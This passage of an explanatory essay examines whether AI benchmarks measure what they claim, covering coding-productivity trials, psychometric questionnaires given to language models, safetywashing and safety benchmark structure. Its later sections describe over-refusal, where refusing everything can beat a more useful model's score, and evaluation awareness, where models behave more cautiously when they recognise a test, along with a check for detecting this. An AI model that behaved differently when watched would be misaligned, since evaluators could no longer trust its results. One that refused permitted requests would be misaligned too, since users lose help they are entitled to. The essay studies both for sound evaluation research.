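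Programming is a less direct case, but scores and outcomes have moved in the same direction. As models improved on coding benchmarks, METR's estimate of how AI changed the time programmers took on tasks went from a 19% increase, for all 16 programmers in the first trial, to an 18% decrease, for the ten who returned for the second. The comparison is imprecise and involves two different groups, and the second trial had problems, so it can't establish how much the benchmark progress helped the programmers. Their reluctance to give up AI is further evidence that the tools had become more useful to them, though perhaps not always faster. Even in the first trial, some programmers said that working with AI took less effort.

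Companies also accept much more AI-written code than they used to. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and that engineers approve it. The payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 code changes a week that were written entirely by agents. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure acceptance rather than benefit. But they show that the rejections in METR's review, which gave each model one attempt with no feedback, don't indicate how much AI code ends up in use.

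To measure the benefit, METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which every programmer gets the same task. Assigning the tasks would prevent programmers from holding back the work that AI does best. But the researchers would have to choose the tasks, and a task that suits every programmer is less likely to resemble the work each one does on a project they have known for years.

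## Behavioural tests: do scores predict how a system will act

A model that saves its users time may still be unsuitable if it writes weaker references for women than for men, or invents an answer when it doesn't know one. These faults concern what a system usually does, and a test of what it can do may not reveal them. Lee Cronbach, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, called these typical and maximum performance. A learner who keeps to the speed limit during a driving test shows that she can, but she may still speed when she drives alone.

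In research on employees, Klehe and Latham (2008) explain that people who know they should give full effort usually do, so differences in their maximum performance mostly reflect ability. Typical performance also reflects choice, effort and persistence. School exams test maximum performance, since pupils know they are being examined and want a good mark. Researchers who test AI systems for safety, honesty or bias usually want to know about typical performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls what a system tends to do its propensity, as opposed to its capability.

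The examination model fits propensities badly, partly because a good answer is easier to fake. A pupil who solves a hard equation must be able to solve it, but a pupil who writes that cheating is wrong need only know what the teacher wants to read. More of a propensity isn't always better, either. A model can be too cautious as well as too reckless, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* places each propensity θ on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives every item a suitable range, from l to u. One simple curve of this kind is

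P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where P is the chance of a suitable response, and σ and a have the same roles as in item response theory. If the suitable range is −1 to 1 and a is 3, a model at 0 responds suitably 91% of the time and a model at 2 only 5% of the time. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for a capability.

Rare failures also matter more in behavioural tests than in capability tests. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, but a million users having one conversation each would encounter it about a hundred times. A high score is usually stronger evidence about a capability than a low one, but a single clear failure can be stronger evidence about a harmful tendency than a long run of good answers.

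### Asking a model about itself

Psychologists often measure typical behaviour with questionnaires, which are cheap and easy to score. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with the same ages and occupations, recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were Black or white, and gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas.

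The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded statements about as consistently as people did, and models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as theory predicts. Answers were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

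None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour. The correlations with the tasks were negative or weakly positive, and the models whose answers looked least sexist or racist tended to do worse on the corresponding task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models compared. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

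The behavioural measures also have faults. The researchers scored the letters by counting words from five lists, such as words about talent or warmth, and calculating how much more often each kind appeared for the sex that stereotypes link it to. A score of 1 should mean no difference. But the printed list of warm, "communal" words includes "her" and "him" and leaves out "his". Two 400-word letters that differ only in their pronouns, each with ten possessives, two object pronouns and eight other communal words, would score 1.21 by this method. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns may account for part of the apparent sexism and some of the differences between models.

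The housing task partly depends on knowledge of Chicago. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, recommended equally prosperous neighbourhoods to Black and white users, while the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B showed the widest gap. A model that has learned nothing about Chicago can't steer anyone towards its poorer districts. Larger models may have learned both which neighbourhoods are rich and which questionnaire answers are acceptable, which could produce the negative correlation. Whatever the cause, the steering would harm users, and the questionnaire would still have failed to reveal it.

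### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires might fail only because their statements don't suit models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras tested this explanation with 300 new items about model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, which held up when he split the data in half.

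Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows how closely the measures agreed across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays within the request) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
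| Guardedness (refuses, acts cautiously) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed on some differences between models, but the models' self-descriptions hardly reflected them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity looks like an exception, but self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

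With 25 models, the results for single traits are imprecise. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the study can't show whether that questionnaire scale works. The interval for the average, from −0.07 to 0.18, is narrow enough to rule out a moderate relationship across the five traits. The study measured behaviour with only twenty requests, four per trait, and a wider set might have revealed more.

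Using models as judges can make a questionnaire seem more valid than it is. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, and this was one of several possible comparisons, but it is a reason to check automatic ratings against human ones before using them for validation.

### Profiles produced by the wording of items

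Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how questionnaire answers can be consistent without reflecting a trait. Careful questionnaires mix statements that indicate the trait with statements that indicate its opposite. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues write an answer as

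x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, b is a bias towards one end of the scale, and ε is noise. Suppose the scale runs from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A worried person might answer 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second. Half the difference between the answers, added to the midpoint of 3, gives a trait of 4, and their average equals the midpoint, so there is no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait of 3, exactly in the middle, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only the first statement, the two would have looked equally neurotic.

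Researchers gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed with forward-keyed statements tended to disagree with reverse-keyed ones, but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. If ρ is the correlation between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from this bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models.

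Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item. Without them the range for models falls only to about 78–87%, so they don't explain the result. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, though still more biased than the average person.

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 questionnaires and tasks, including choices between lotteries. The fewer reverse-keyed items an instrument had, the more consistent the models' answers looked (a correlation of −0.95). The answers would have passed an ordinary reliability check on instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, but the consistency disappeared on balanced ones. Choosing different items could therefore make the same model appear to have a different personality. The lottery tasks had the same problem, because a model that always picks option B looks like a risk-taker if B is usually the risky option.

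These results cover only personality and risk, and describe models in their default state. They also don't fully explain Contreras's findings, because he reverse-keyed about half of his items, and scores on the three traits that kept a good mix of reverse-keyed and ordinary items still failed to predict people's ratings.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists, shares Sühr and colleagues' doubt about whether models can have human traits at all. A model may output "I worry about the future" because those words often occur together in text, and nobody has shown that it has the lasting self that anxiety involves in people. A developer who just wants to predict which model will write long replies can ignore this doubt, because that only needs a score that predicts length. To say that a model is anxious, a researcher would have to show that something in the model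 functions as anxiety does in people.

### What safety benchmarks have in common

Most safety benchmarks test how a model responds to requests rather than how it describes itself, which brings them closer to measuring behaviour. However, *Safetywashing* (2024) reported that, across dozens of chat models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to.

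If a safety benchmark correlates at 0.90 with general capability, the two share 81% of their variance. If another 10% of the safety score's variance is noise, only 9% is left for anything specific to safety. Such a benchmark lacks the discriminant evidence needed to show that it measures a separate attribute. For example, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions may mostly measure whether they know the facts.

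A score can be accurate even if it correlates strongly with general capability. More capable models may state fewer falsehoods, and the test is still useful to someone who only wants to know how often a model is wrong. Well-funded developers may also spend more on both capability and safety, which would make the two scores rise together. The correlation mainly undermines the claim that a rising score shows that safety research is working. *Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

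In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether eight safety benchmarks measure the same thing. They collected responses from 192 models and ran a factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

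Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on two benchmarks that reward refusal. A model that refuses everything can therefore have a higher average score than a more useful one. Suppose a suite has five tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything averages 83%, while a model that refuses 85% of the harmful requests and answers 70% of the harmless ones averages 82.5%.

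The names of the factors need more support, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge. The three groups of benchmarks also match three ways of marking answers. Language models mark the answers to the four benchmarks in the refusal group, a search for fixed phrases marks those in the contextual-harm group's two, and smaller trained programs mark those in the truthfulness group's two. Some of the structure may come from these marking methods, and scoring all the responses in the same way would show how much. The factor analysis included only safety benchmarks, so it can't show how far each factor reflects general capability.

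### The same questions inside a product

Evaluators usually send benchmark questions through an API, a connection that lets one program query another, but most people use a model through a chat page with its own hidden instructions and filters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the corresponding API model, GPT-5.3 Instant. The researchers put 401 questions to each, three times with web search and three times without. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several areas of safety.

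| Benchmark | Web search | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case, and on SafetyBench it reversed which of the API and the chat page scored higher. On BBQ, the differences between the API and the chat page could be due to chance. When a question was repeated under the same conditions, the answer changed at least once for 6% to 21% of questions, depending on the condition. The API and the chat page disagreed with each other somewhat more often than either disagreed with itself on repeated questions, so random variation doesn't explain all of the difference.

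A score from the API without search is therefore a slightly inaccurate guide to the product, and may be too high or too low. The error may be enough to change a buyer's choice between models a few points apart. The comparison covers one product in one week, without user accounts or long conversations, and all the questions are multiple choice. Many of them test whether the model can recognise safe or fair answers, which is closer to maximum performance than to how it behaves when a user wants help with something else.

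Encarnación and colleagues also argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get round it by asking again. This is reasonable, but they have little evidence for it, because the model declined to answer only six times in 4,812 responses, always on BBQ questions, where an answer would have done little harm.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may act differently if the input shows that it is being tested, for example through an unlikely story or a familiar question format. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 80% of a benchmark's items and acts safely on 99% of those and 90% of the rest. It will score 97.2%. If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, it will fail 10% of the time, more than three times its 2.8% failure rate on the benchmark.

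People do something similar when they answer to please an examiner. A job applicant who reads "I always finish what I start" knows which answer the employer prefers. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires also moved towards the socially desirable end as the number of questions grew. Contreras reports that the shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 88th percentile.

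A job applicant wants the job, but a model's answers could shift without any such aim, because training rewarded careful replies to inputs that looked like tests. Recognising a test can also make a model act worse, if the input suggests that nothing in the scenario is real. Evaluators therefore need to measure how the model's behaviour changes, as well as whether it recognises the test. They can run the same task with and without the details that reveal it is a test. This is hard to do with an applicant, who remembers the first attempt.

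Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how such a change affects a safety score. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 harmful requests. When the instruction applied to every request, the models' estimated strictness rose by a median of 1.69 units. On a typical item (with a discrimination of 1), that would raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%. The experiment shows how far deliberate caution can move a score, but not how often models recognise tests without being told.

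The researchers also tried to detect the change from the answers alone. A model that is extra cautious on only some requests produces an odd pattern, such as refusing requests that few models refuse while answering ones that most models refuse. A statistical check for such patterns caught at least 90% of these models, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal ones. If one model in twenty behaved this way, about two-thirds of the flagged models would be normal. The check caught only 35% of models that were extra cautious on every request, because they looked like ordinary strict models. Comparing them with their earlier results caught 84%, but that method needs an earlier result obtained without the extra caution, which would not exist for a model that had recognised every previous test.

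### Watching systems in use

Records of real conversations avoid much of this problem, since nothing in them was written as a test. They contain the requests people make when using the product, and there are enough of them to reveal faults that occur once in 10,000 conversations. They can also supply the criterion that most safety benchmarks lack. If models with better benchmark scores gave fewer harmful replies or drew fewer complaints among similar users, that would be evidence that the benchmark predicts how models act.

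Even complete records of real conversations don't show some faults. A woman who receives a lukewarm reference letter from a model can't tell whether a man would have received a warmer one. Finding such bias requires pairs of requests that differ in a single detail, and these are rare in real use. Comparisons between products are also unreliable because their users differ. A model that refuses 5% of requests may be no stricter than one that refuses 2% if its users ask for more dangerous things. And real conversations have no answer key, so someone has to judge which replies were harmful, often without knowing what the user did next.

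Records of use also arrive too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model. The company that runs the product usually holds them, and users' privacy limits who else can read them. Evaluators can instead work like mystery shoppers, whom shop staff can't distinguish from customers. They can take real requests, with permission and without personal details, change one fact at a time and send them through the public product. This method keeps experimental control and removes many of the signs of a test, though evaluators would still have to check that the model can't distinguish their requests from other users' requests.
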